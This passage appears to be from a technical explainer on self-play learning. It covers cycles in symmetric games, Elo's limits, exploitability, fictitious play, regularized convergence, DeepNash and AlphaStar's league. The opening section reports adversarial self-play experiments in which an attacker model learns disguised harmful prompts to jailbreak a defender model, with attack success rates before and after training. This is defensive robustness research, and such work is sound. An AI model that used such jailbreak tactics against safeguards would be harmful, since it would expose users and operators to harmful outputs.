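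The evidence therefore has to come mainly from the experiments. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model. The attack success rate is the share of disguised harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the last column measures general helpfulness. Some versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's abilities.

| Training | Attack success | Compliance with disguised harmless prompts | Win rate against GPT-4o |
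|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks, but much of this improvement didn't carry over to new prompts. The classifier trained on one-step attacks failed in the same way, because its loss was fixed and easy to lower but didn't measure robustness to other attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play.

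Self-play didn't give better results on every test. With conversations included, it only matched defender-only training on some of the harmful-prompt benchmarks, and on a Llama model it reduced general helpfulness by 13.5% in relative terms. The prompts used to measure the attack success rates in the table also come from the same collection as the training requests, which may make all the trained versions look better than they are. The choice of judge is a less serious concern, since the gains persisted when other judges scored the answers.

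A stricter test uses an attacker that adapts to the finished defender, which is closer to the best response used to define the worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues ran three such automated attackers against three Qwen models, and self-play lowered the success rate in every case. But the strongest attacker, which works over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 62% to 80% of its attempts after training, down from 76% to 88%.

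## What does a player improve when it trains against itself?

The player can't be improving its score against itself, because that score never changes. Write f(a, b) for the average payoff of a player with parameters a against a player with parameters b. In a zero-sum game that is also symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options,

f(a, b) = −f(b, a).

Setting b = a gives f(a, a) = −f(a, a), so f(a, a) = 0 for every a. A beginner and a champion both break even against copies of themselves. Chess isn't quite symmetric because White moves first, but playing two games with colours swapped and averaging the results restores the symmetry.

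In the simplest version, which Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, call naive self-play, the opponent is always the latest copy of the player. The update follows the derivative of f in its first argument only, with the opponent held at the current copy:

a_new = a + η·∂f(a, b)/∂a, evaluated at b = a.

If the software differentiated f(a, a) through both arguments, the two parts of the gradient would cancel and the player would not change. Unlike the bread trader, a self-play learner has to hold the other side fixed to get a nonzero gradient. Whether the resulting updates improve anything depends on the form of f.

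### A game of pure skill and a game of pure cycles

Suppose each player has one parameter and the first player's payoff is f(a, b) = a − b. The derivative with respect to a is 1 against any opponent, so every update raises a, and a is a fixed measure of skill. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if f(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) for some rating function r. Self-play in such a game is ordinary gradient ascent on r.

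Self-play seems unnecessary here, since training against any fixed opponent would follow the same gradient. It becomes useful when the payoff is the probability of winning. In the Elo system, devised for chess, a player rated d points above its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A player 800 points ahead wins 99% of the time, and a small gain in rating raises its chance of winning only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would against an equal. Self-play supplies an equal opponent at every step. The updates raise the same rating function throughout, even though the opponent changes.

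Now suppose each player has two parameters and f(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Balduzzi and colleagues call this the disc game because they restrict the players to a disc around the origin. The derivative of f with respect to a is (b₂, −b₁), which becomes (a₂, −a₁) when b = a. This direction is always at right angles to a, so with very small steps the player circles the origin, as the two learners did in the xy game. The table shows the path of a player that starts at (1, 0).

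| Progress around the circle | Position | Payoff against the starting player |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | (0, −1) | 1 |
| Half turn | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Three-quarter turn | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Full turn | (1, 0) | 0 |

Players in this game are points on a disc, and each new copy in training beats the one just before it. But once the player has moved three-quarters of the way around the disc, it loses to the version that began training. It hasn't improved overall, because every player's wins against one half of the disc exactly balance its losses against the other half. Rock-paper-scissors is this game restricted to three evenly spaced points on a circle.

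The same formula describes a game of pure skill if every player's second parameter is 1, because a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ then reduces to a₁ − b₁. Whether the disc game has cycles therefore depends on the players as well as the rules. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* that a finite group of players in the disc game has a cycle through all of them if the origin lies inside the polygon they span, and no cycles if it lies outside.

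### Separating the two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. First choose a population of opponents, and let r(a) be player a's average payoff against it. Then

f(a, b) = [r(a) − r(b)] + c(a, b),

where c is whatever remains. Every player's average of c over the population is zero. The proof uses the same mathematics as the decomposition by Candogan and colleagues, but the network here links players who meet in a match.

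Suppose Ana beats Ben by 4 points on average, Ben beats Cleo by 4, and Cleo beats Ana by 1. If we count each player's result against themselves as 0, the average payoffs are 1 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −1 for Cleo.

| Match | Payoff to the first player | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana against Ben | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben against Cleo | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo against Ana | 1 | −2 | 3 |

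Ana has the highest rating and Cleo the lowest, but Cleo beats Ana.

These ratings depend on the population. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, proves that the split is unique when the population is uniform. But if two copies of Cleo join the three players, Ana's average falls to 0.2 and Ben's rises to 1.6, although nobody has learned anything. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes averaging over a Nash equilibrium of the population, so that adding copies doesn't change the ratings. Here the equilibrium mixes Ana, Ben and Cleo in the ratio 4:1:4, and extra copies of Cleo share Cleo's portion. All three players average 0 against this mixture, so the method ranks them equally.

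Even when a game has a real skill component, self-play may fail to raise it. Take

f(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

A player's rating is a₁, its average payoff against a population centred on the origin. The self-play update is (1 + a₂, −a₁). Starting from (0, 0), the player circles the point (0, −1), and on every lap its rating rises to 1, falls to −1 and returns to 0. Training against the whole population would move the player in the direction (1, 0) and raise its rating steadily. Hernandez and colleagues also observed cycling when they trained several versions of self-play with PPO in a simple environment.

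### What an Elo rating leaves out

An Elo rating is a single number, and the difference between two players' ratings determines the predicted odds of their match. Rating differences always add up to zero around a loop, but the payoffs from Ana to Ben to Cleo and back to Ana add up to 9. That 9 comes entirely from the cyclic part of the payoffs, which no ratings can reproduce. The best-fitting ratings for rock, paper and scissors are equal, so the predicted chance of winning is 50% in every match.

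This can make a training curve misleading. Suppose the payoff in the disc game is the log odds of winning, and the player moves around the unit circle in steps of a tenth of a radian. Each copy then beats its predecessor 52.5% of the time, a difference of about 17 Elo points. If developers rate each copy only by its matches against the previous one, the player's rating rises by about 1,090 points per lap, even though each lap returns it to the strategy it started with. Matches against much older copies would expose the error.

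Elo can also fail when there are no cycles. Bertrand and colleagues describe three players, where the first has a slight edge over both others and the second has a large edge over the third. If a slight edge means a 55% chance of winning and a large edge means 95%, the first player averages 1.10 wins over its two matches and the second averages 1.40. When everyone plays everyone equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings follow total wins, so the second player ranks above the first even though it loses to the first more often than it wins. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) shows that transforming the payoffs before fitting the ratings can restore the right order in such cases.

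### Measuring a population instead

Balduzzi and colleagues propose measuring a whole population of players, because a cyclic game may have no best player. They compare populations P and Q through a game in which each side chooses a mixture of its own members. They call the payoff to P when both sides play an equilibrium of this game the relative population performance.

Against the group of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana alone scores −1, because the group responds with Cleo. Ana and Ben together score −0.44 by using Ana eight times in nine, and all three together score 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding members to a population never lowers its score against a fixed rival population. If the rival includes every possible player, the amount by which the population scores below zero is the exploitability of its best mixture.

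This means the population's performance never falls during training, so its negative is a Lyapunov function. But it may be a weak one, because the guarantee comes from never discarding members. A population that gained only useless members would have the same performance as before. Performance also measures the population as a whole, while each new member still trains on a loss that depends on the existing members.

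The measure also misses some of what is worth learning. Two populations might each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors, with a win worth 1 point in the first and 0.1 in the second. They tie because each can play its members equally often, but the first wins ten times as many points against an opponent that always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore define effective diversity as the average payoff to the first of two members drawn independently from the population's equilibrium mixture, with losses counted as zero. Effective diversity is 1/3 for the first population and 1/30 for the second. It is zero when one member beats all the others.

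The rectified Nash response algorithm trains each member of the equilibrium mixture only against members that it beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the algorithm on two games about dividing limited resources. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The algorithm did best in both games and self-play did worst, though the comparison set only self-play's final player against the other methods' whole populations. When the researchers kept all its past copies, self-play was still worst in the second game, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly beat two of the population methods. Much of the benefit in Blotto may therefore come from keeping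 old players. The researchers chose both games because they are highly cyclic, so the results don't show how much a population helps in less cyclic games.

### The geometry of games of skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have both a strong transitive part, because players want to improve with practice, and cycles, because players want a choice of styles. According to the hypothesis, there are few cycles among the worst strategies, many at middling skill and few again near the top. Plotted with skill as height and cyclicity as width, such a game looks like a spinning top.

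The formal version sorts the strategies into layers. Every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The layers grow in size from the top down to the largest one, then shrink. Rock-paper-scissors has a single layer of three strategies, while a game without cycles or draws has one strategy per layer. Any finite game fits the definition with all its strategies in one layer, so the hypothesis is informative only when there are many layers.

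Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games have enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill. If both players can exchange n bits of information through their moves while either can still win, then the game contains every possible pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies. Each strategy first encodes its own number in its moves, reads the opponent's number, and then plays to win or lose as the pattern requires. In Go, players can exchange about 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, and the proof doesn't show how large the cycles are among the strongest strategies.

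To test for the predicted shape, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 strategies per game from search programs, varying the search depth and the random choices and including programs that tried to lose. They then found an equilibrium of the sampled strategies, grouped the strategies it used into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated this on the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles. All nine games had the predicted shape, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Go on tiny boards and StarCraft II, for which they used agents from the AlphaStar project.

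Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion human chess games and found the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). The chess evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. Each "strategy" is a band of ratings, which averages over players with different styles. Where two bands had no recorded games against each other, the researchers filled in the Elo prediction, which can't contain a cycle. Few people play at the extreme ratings, so this may have helped make the ends of the shape look narrow.

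### How large a pool of opponents?

If the hypothesis holds, it determines how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose training keeps a pool of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a newcomer that beats the entire pool. The newcomer can't come from a layer below that of the pool's strongest member. If the pool contains that member's whole layer, the newcomer must come from a higher one, because any player in the same layer is already in the pool and would have to beat itself.

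Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process converges in a layered game if the pool is at least as large as the widest layer. If the strongest member is already above the widest layer, the pool only needs to be as large as that member's layer. Naive self-play, which uses a pool of one, is therefore enough when there are no cycles. A learner that starts from human games or uses search may begin high enough to need only a small pool.

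In their simulations, the newcomer had to beat the pool only on average, and the researchers always chose the weakest strategy that qualified. In the real games, small pools cycled, but above some critical size nearly all runs reached the best strategies. In the disc game, no pool size stopped the cycling. Sanjaya and colleagues found that, with their chess data, pools of 50 or more converged. These simulations selected from existing strategies, so they leave out how hard it is to find a better strategy by training.

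### What would count against the hypothesis

A counterexample would be a game that people play for skill but whose clusters keep growing towards the top. Clusters grow this way in Colonel Blotto, because a strong player must mix over every ordering of its coins to stay unpredictable, and they appear to do so in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Czarnecki and colleagues set both aside as games invented for study. That is reasonable for these two, but the hypothesis would be untestable if its defenders excluded every failure this way. Full-scale poker would be a fairer test, since it also rewards unpredictability and people play it for skill.

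The shape could also be a product of sampling. Czarnecki and colleagues show that random payoffs produce a spinning top when each strategy's skill is drawn from a bell curve and every match adds some noise. Most strategies then have middling skill, so there are more near-equals to form cycles. When they spread Elo ratings evenly and added noise, the resulting games did not have the shape. A better test would sample the same number of strategies at each skill level. If the bulge disappeared, that would count against the hypothesis.

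The StarCraft II result is particularly open to this doubt. The later AlphaStar agents had trained to beat the earlier ones, which never trained against their successors, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the narrow bottom. The evidence for a narrow top is also limited, because even the deepest searches they ran could not play many of the board games strongly. The most important part of the hypothesis for self-play is that a strong player can keep improving against very few opponents. Long cycles among the best programs for full-sized Go or chess would contradict it.

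## Can Nash equilibrium or exploitability serve as the objective of self-play?

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the best candidate for a fixed objective because it depends only on the player's own strategy and the rules of the game, and it is lowest exactly at equilibrium. However, ordinary self-play does not perform descent on exploitability.

Write f(b, x) for the average payoff of an opponent with strategy b against a player with strategy x. The exploitability of x is

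E(x) = max f(b, x) − v,

where the maximum is over all opposing strategies b, and v is the value of the game, meaning the opponent's payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so the exploitability of a mixture is the largest of the three payoffs s − p, r − s and p − r.

| Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
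|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For a pair of strategies, researchers often report NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel in this sum, so NashConv equals the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities.

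Unlike an Elo rating, exploitability doesn't depend on which opponents are in training. It is the same kind of function as the worst-case loss in adversarial training, with the best-responding opponent in place of the perfect attacker. It is convex in the strategy's probabilities because it is the maximum of several linear functions, so every local minimum is a global minimum. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network computes the probabilities and training adjusts the network's weights.

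Exploitability ignores how much a strategy wins against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who always plays rock, choosing each move with equal probability earns 0 on average and always playing paper earns 1, yet always playing paper has the highest possible exploitability.

### Exploitability under self-play

Suppose a player uses the replicator rule to train against a copy of its current strategy. The average payoff against a copy is 0, so the probability of each shape changes at a rate equal to that probability times the shape's payoff. That makes the rate r(s − p) for r, p(r − s) for p and s(p − r) for s.

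The logarithms of the three probabilities therefore change at the rates s − p, r − s and p − r, which add up to zero. This means that the product r·p·s never changes. A player that starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) keeps a product of 0.03 and can't reach the equilibrium, where the product is 1/27, or about 0.037. It follows a closed loop instead:

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Exploitability |
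|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | Paper | 0.300 |
| 0.333 | 0.479 | 0.188 | Paper or scissors | 0.145 |
| 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Scissors | 0.300 |
| 0.188 | 0.333 | 0.479 | Scissors or rock | 0.145 |
| 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | Rock | 0.300 |
| 0.479 | 0.188 | 0.333 | Rock or paper | 0.145 |

Exploitability halves and doubles three times in each lap of the loop, and the cycle never ends. It is still a fixed function that ranks any two snapshots, but it isn't a Lyapunov function for this process, because the updates respond to the current copy whereas exploitability depends on the best response. At the start of the loop the copy plays mostly rock, so the player shifts towards paper, and it keeps doing so even after it plays paper often enough for a best response to exploit that.

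### The average strategy converges

Over a full lap, the logarithm of r returns to its starting value, so its rate of change, s − p, averages zero. The average of s therefore equals the average of p. By the same argument for the other shapes, all three averages are equal, so each is 1/3. The average iterate has an exploitability of 0 after every lap, while the last iterate's exploitability never falls below 0.145.

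More generally, if two learners in a zero-sum game have average regret that vanishes, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Regret is measured against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which is a best response to the opponent's average strategy. When we add the two players' average regrets, their actual earnings cancel, and the sum is exactly the total exploitability of the two average strategies. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) credits this link to Freund and Schapire (1999) and notes that standard algorithms, whose total regret after t rounds grows like √t, give averages that converge at the rate 1/√t.

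Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, is the oldest method of this kind. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock and keep their current move when it ties with another as the best response. They play paper for the next 3 rounds, scissors for 6, rock for 9, paper for 12, and so on. The exploitability of their average strategy falls from 0.08 after 100 rounds to 0.0082 after 10,000.

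Their current strategy always has an exploitability of 1, because it is a single shape. At round 10,000 they are in the middle of a run of 246 identical moves, and an opponent who noticed would win every remaining round of the run.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. The exploitability of the averages can rise temporarily, as it does here from 0.33 to 0.5 between the third and fourth rounds, but it can't rise in continuous time. There, each player's best-response payoff moves towards that player's current payoff at a rate equal to the gap between them divided by t. The total exploitability W is the sum of the two best-response payoffs, and the current payoffs cancel in this sum because the game is zero-sum. W therefore changes at the rate −W/t, which makes it a strict Lyapunov function that falls in proportion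 to 1/t. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) attributes a Lyapunov proof of this rate to Harris in 1998.

With separate rounds, convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, which is the rate in the rock-paper-scissors example. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted this with a game of ten moves per player in which the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then gave a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the rate is t^(−1/k). The game for k = 8 has 76 moves per player, and reducing the gap to a tenth of its size takes about a hundred million times as many rounds.

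The average may also never settle on one strategy. Suppose one player hides a coin worth 1 in either hand and the other wins it by pointing to the hand that holds it, but the hider can pay the guesser ¼ instead of playing. The guesser then guarantees an expected payoff of ¼ by pointing left with any probability between ¼ and ¾, so all these strategies are equilibrium strategies with zero exploitability. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in games of this type, the average approaches the set of equilibrium strategies but can't converge to any one of them if the player starts with no prior beliefs, however it breaks ties.

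### Is the average's objective also the player's?

Developers can turn the average into an actual player. In a single-round game, they only need to store every past strategy and draw one at random before each match. This player's exploitability does tend to zero, so exploitability makes sense as an objective of the whole procedure of training, storing and drawing.

It makes much less sense to attribute that objective to the current player. The replicator update uses only the payoffs against the current copy, so it would be the same if nobody computed an average. The average can be close to an equilibrium without the current player moving toward it, just as the Earth's average position over a year is close to the Sun although the Earth isn't on its way there.

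Fictitious play is a harder case because each player does track an average of past moves, but it tracks the opponent's average to exploit it. In self-play the two averages are the same, so whenever the players have played rock too often, they respond with paper, which keeps the long-run proportions balanced. The rule does produce this balance, but it never makes the player's next move less exploitable.

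The distinction matters in practice for neural networks because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their strategies. If a player shows heads with probability s(θ), where s is the sigmoid function, then parameters of 0 and 4 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, but the average parameter of 2 gives 0.88. Neural Fictitious Self-Play, a version of the method that *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) describes for games with several moves in sequence, avoids this problem by training a second network to imitate past best responses. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) say in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that it needs two data sets, 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

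### Descending exploitability directly

A learner could instead train against a best response to its current strategy. If it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best response is paper, so exploitability is r − s, the probability of rock minus that of scissors. A gradient descent step on exploitability therefore moves probability from rock to scissors. A step of 0.05 gives (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and lowers exploitability from 0.3 to 0.2. Self-play at the same point would mainly raise the probability of paper.

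This literally makes exploitability the current player's objective, although steps can overshoot where two best responses tie, as in adversarial training. Lockhart and colleagues proposed a method of this type, exploitability descent, in 2019, but Perolat and colleagues point out that it requires an exact best response at every update. In a large game, that means solving a full reinforcement learning problem before each step. If the learner uses an approximate best response instead, it may reduce only its losses to that opponent, which is how classifiers trained on weak attacks failed.

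### Making the last iterate converge

Regularization offers a cheaper way to stop the cycling. Perolat and colleagues change the reward for each action a to

reward(a) − η·ln(π(a)/μ(a)) + η·ln(π′(a′)/μ′(a′)),

where π is the player's strategy, μ is a fixed reference strategy, and the primes mark the opponent's. A player now pays for choosing an action more often than the reference does and collects the same kind of payment from the opponent, so the game stays zero-sum. On average, the payment is η times the KL divergence from the reference, the penalty that developers of language models also use.

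In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference strategy, the product r·p·s now rises to 1/27 instead of staying constant, and the player spirals into the equilibrium. In general, the modified game has a single equilibrium π*. In a single-round game, the KL divergence from π* to the current strategies, summed over the players, falls at a rate of at least η times its current value. This sum is therefore a strict Lyapunov function, and the last iterate converges. When η is small, exploitability can still rise and fall along the way, but its swings shrink.

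However, π* is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a related method, in which stronger regularization speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game. Perolat and colleagues remove this shift by solving the modified game, using its solution as the next reference, and repeating. The table shows this procedure in matching pennies with η = 0.2, starting from a reference in which both players are almost certain to show heads.

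| Round of the procedure | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | Total exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| First solution | 0.897 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
| Second solution | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.28 |
| Third solution | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.05 |

They proved that the solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game when every equilibrium gives each action some probability, and conjectured that the condition is unnecessary. In experiments on Leduc poker, a small poker game, they gradually weakened the penalty instead and reached a NashConv of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Neural Fictitious Self-Play. Training could diverge when the penalty became too weak.

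Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the repeated procedure to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵³⁵ possible states. They decided against minimizing exploitability directly because computing best responses in Stratego is intractable. Their program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs.

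These results show that DeepNash plays very well, but they don't measure its exploitability, since a strategy can beat every available opponent and still lose badly to a best response. The convergence proof doesn't establish how exploitable DeepNash is either. It assumes that the players solve each modified game exactly, whereas DeepNash trains a neural network on sampled games for a fixed number of steps and then removes some low-probability moves. The developers also couldn't use the Lyapunov function to check progress, because computing it requires the solution that training is meant to find.

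### Several equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter much which equilibrium a player learns. All equilibria give that player the same payoff, and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Neither property holds in all games. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each chooses a side of the road, earning 1 if both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria, but a driver who learned one will crash into a driver who learned the other. Both choosing at random with equal probability is a third equilibrium, with an average payoff of ½ instead of 1.

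NashConv is zero at all three equilibria, and descending it can make both drivers worse off. If each chooses left 60% of the time, each earns 0.52 and could earn 0.6 by always choosing left while the other driver stays at 60%, so NashConv is 0.16. Descending NashConv from there lowers both drivers' probability of choosing left to 50% and their payoffs to 0.5 each. If each driver instead follows the gradient of its own payoff, both end up always choosing left and earn 1 each, although NashConv first rises to 0.25.

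Convergence is also less reliable outside zero-sum games. *Finite-Sample Guarantees* cites Lloyd Shapley's example of a two-player game with three actions in which even the averages of fictitious play fail to converge.

### A game in which every rule of a certain kind fails

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, asked whether some better learning rule might converge to equilibrium in every game. They proved that none can, given a demanding definition of convergence. Their proof uses the following game, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

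| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. A path that changes one player's choice at a time connects them all: it starts at row 1 and column 1, then moves to column 3, row 2, column 2, row 3, column 1 and back to row 1. At each step, the player who changes is indifferent between the two choices, so mixtures of the two are also equilibria. Together, these cells and mixtures form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies.

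The theorem covers any rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, meaning that the players' next strategies depend only on their current ones. It requires the equilibria to be exactly the points to which the process can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. By a theorem of Charles Conley's, such a process would have a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls everywhere except at the equilibria. But the space of strategies has no holes, so a continuous process can't pull all of it onto a loop of equilibria, because that would require tearing the space. The process must therefore stay away from the equilibria when it starts from certain points.

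A perfect loop depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost all games lack. Milionis and colleagues show that small changes to the payoffs don't remove the obstacle if the aim is to converge to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some small ε by switching strategy. Their calculations extend the result to ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

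The theorem's assumptions don't rule out every learning rule. Fictitious play has a memory, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and Milionis and colleagues note that some randomized rules almost certainly reach approximate equilibria. In zero-sum games, the equilibria form a convex set, which can't be a loop. In any game without ties of this kind, a simple rule meets the full requirement by choosing one equilibrium and moving the players straight towards it at a speed proportional to NashConv. Exploitability then determines only the players' speed, since their direction depends on the equilibrium chosen in advance.

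A learner that already knew the equilibrium wouldn't need to learn it. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) formalise this objection by asking whether players could efficiently compute each step of a convergent learning rule. One such rule moves straight towards an equilibrium. If players could compute its steps efficiently, they could find an equilibrium by computing the rule's direction at one point and then searching along that line, which Biggar and colleagues show can be done quickly. This would give a fast way to find equilibria in all games, which complexity theorists write as P = PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

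Another of their theorems applies to exploitability. If a learning rule and a Lyapunov function for it were both easy to compute in every game, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem, in which one takes improving steps until none remains. This would make the problem classes PPAD and CLS identical, which researchers also consider unlikely. NashConv is easy to compute in a two-player game given as a payoff table. So unless PPAD and CLS are identical, no efficient rule can, in every such game, lower NashConv at each step until it reaches an equilibrium.

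It is still an open question whether an efficient rule could converge without an easily computed Lyapunov function. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the existence of such a rule would imply P = PPAD, but they also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the question. They suggest treating the long-run behaviour of the replicator rule, including its cycles, as the "meaning" of a game instead of equilibrium.

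### The solution concept as the objective

Researchers in coevolutionary computation met these problems before deep learning. Their algorithms evolve populations whose members earn fitness by competing with one another, so a member's fitness changes as the populations do. In his 2004 dissertation on solution concepts in coevolutionary algorithms, Sevan Ficici argued that a solution concept, unlike a changing fitness score, provides a fixed division of the possible outcomes into solutions and non-solutions. On this view, the solution concept is the real objective of the search, and many apparent failures of coevolution come from using an algorithm suited to one solution concept when the researcher wants another.

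A developer designing an algorithm to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit shouldn't select players by their average score against the current population, because that rewards players for beating the particular opponents in it.

A solution concept defines success but doesn't determine what the process does. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is an equal mixture of the three moves. The plain replicator rule circles this mixture, its usual finite-step version spirals away from it, and the regularized version converges to it. All three have the same Nash equilibrium as their solution concept. If the solution concept were enough to give a process its objective, the version that spirals away from equilibrium would have the same objective as the one that converges to it.

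Perolat and colleagues' statement that DeepNash's "only goal during training is to learn a Nash equilibrium policy" is similarly ambiguous. It accurately describes why the developers chose the algorithm and what result they wanted. But the updates increase a penalized reward against the current copy of the agent, and their formulas do not include an equilibrium of Stratego.

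## Do large self-play systems cycle, forget or remain exploitable?

In DeepMind's StarCraft II tests, agents trained by plain self-play forgot what they had learned earlier, and practice against old opponents largely fixed this. Exploitability has been harder to remove. Go programs that play far better than any human can still lose most of their games to an opponent trained specifically to beat them, even after nine rounds of training against such opponents.

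A player forgets when it can no longer beat opponents it used to beat, and it cycles when it keeps returning to strategies it had abandoned. A player can avoid both and still be exploitable, because some strategy it has never faced may beat it.

### The AlphaStar league

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

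An army that beats one opponent may lose badly to another, so the developers expected plain self-play to go in circles. They trained a league instead, made up of twelve learning agents and a growing collection of frozen copies. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The agents had three different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the players that the developers wanted to keep. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players. The other 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
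- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from the imitation stage.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, trained against all the frozen players to find strategies that nobody in the league could handle. They added copies under a similar rule and then had a 25% chance of starting again.

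A main exploiter approximates a best response to the main agents, so it gives developers a rough test of how exploitable those agents are during training. It can succeed with a surprise attack that works only against the current main agents, even if it isn't a good player in general. Once a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, the main agents have to learn to stop the attack.

### Practising against the hardest opponents

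Fictitious self-play, the neural-network descendant of fictitious play, trains against all past versions equally often. Vinyals and colleagues found this wasteful because the learner already beats most of those versions nearly every time. Their alternative, prioritized fictitious self-play, chooses a frozen opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − x_B)ᵖ,

where x_B is the learner's current chance of beating B, and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents.

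Suppose the league holds 100 frozen players. The learner beats 99 of them 95% of the time but wins 10% of its games against the last one. Equal sampling would give that last player 1% of the games, while prioritized sampling with p = 2 would give it 77%.

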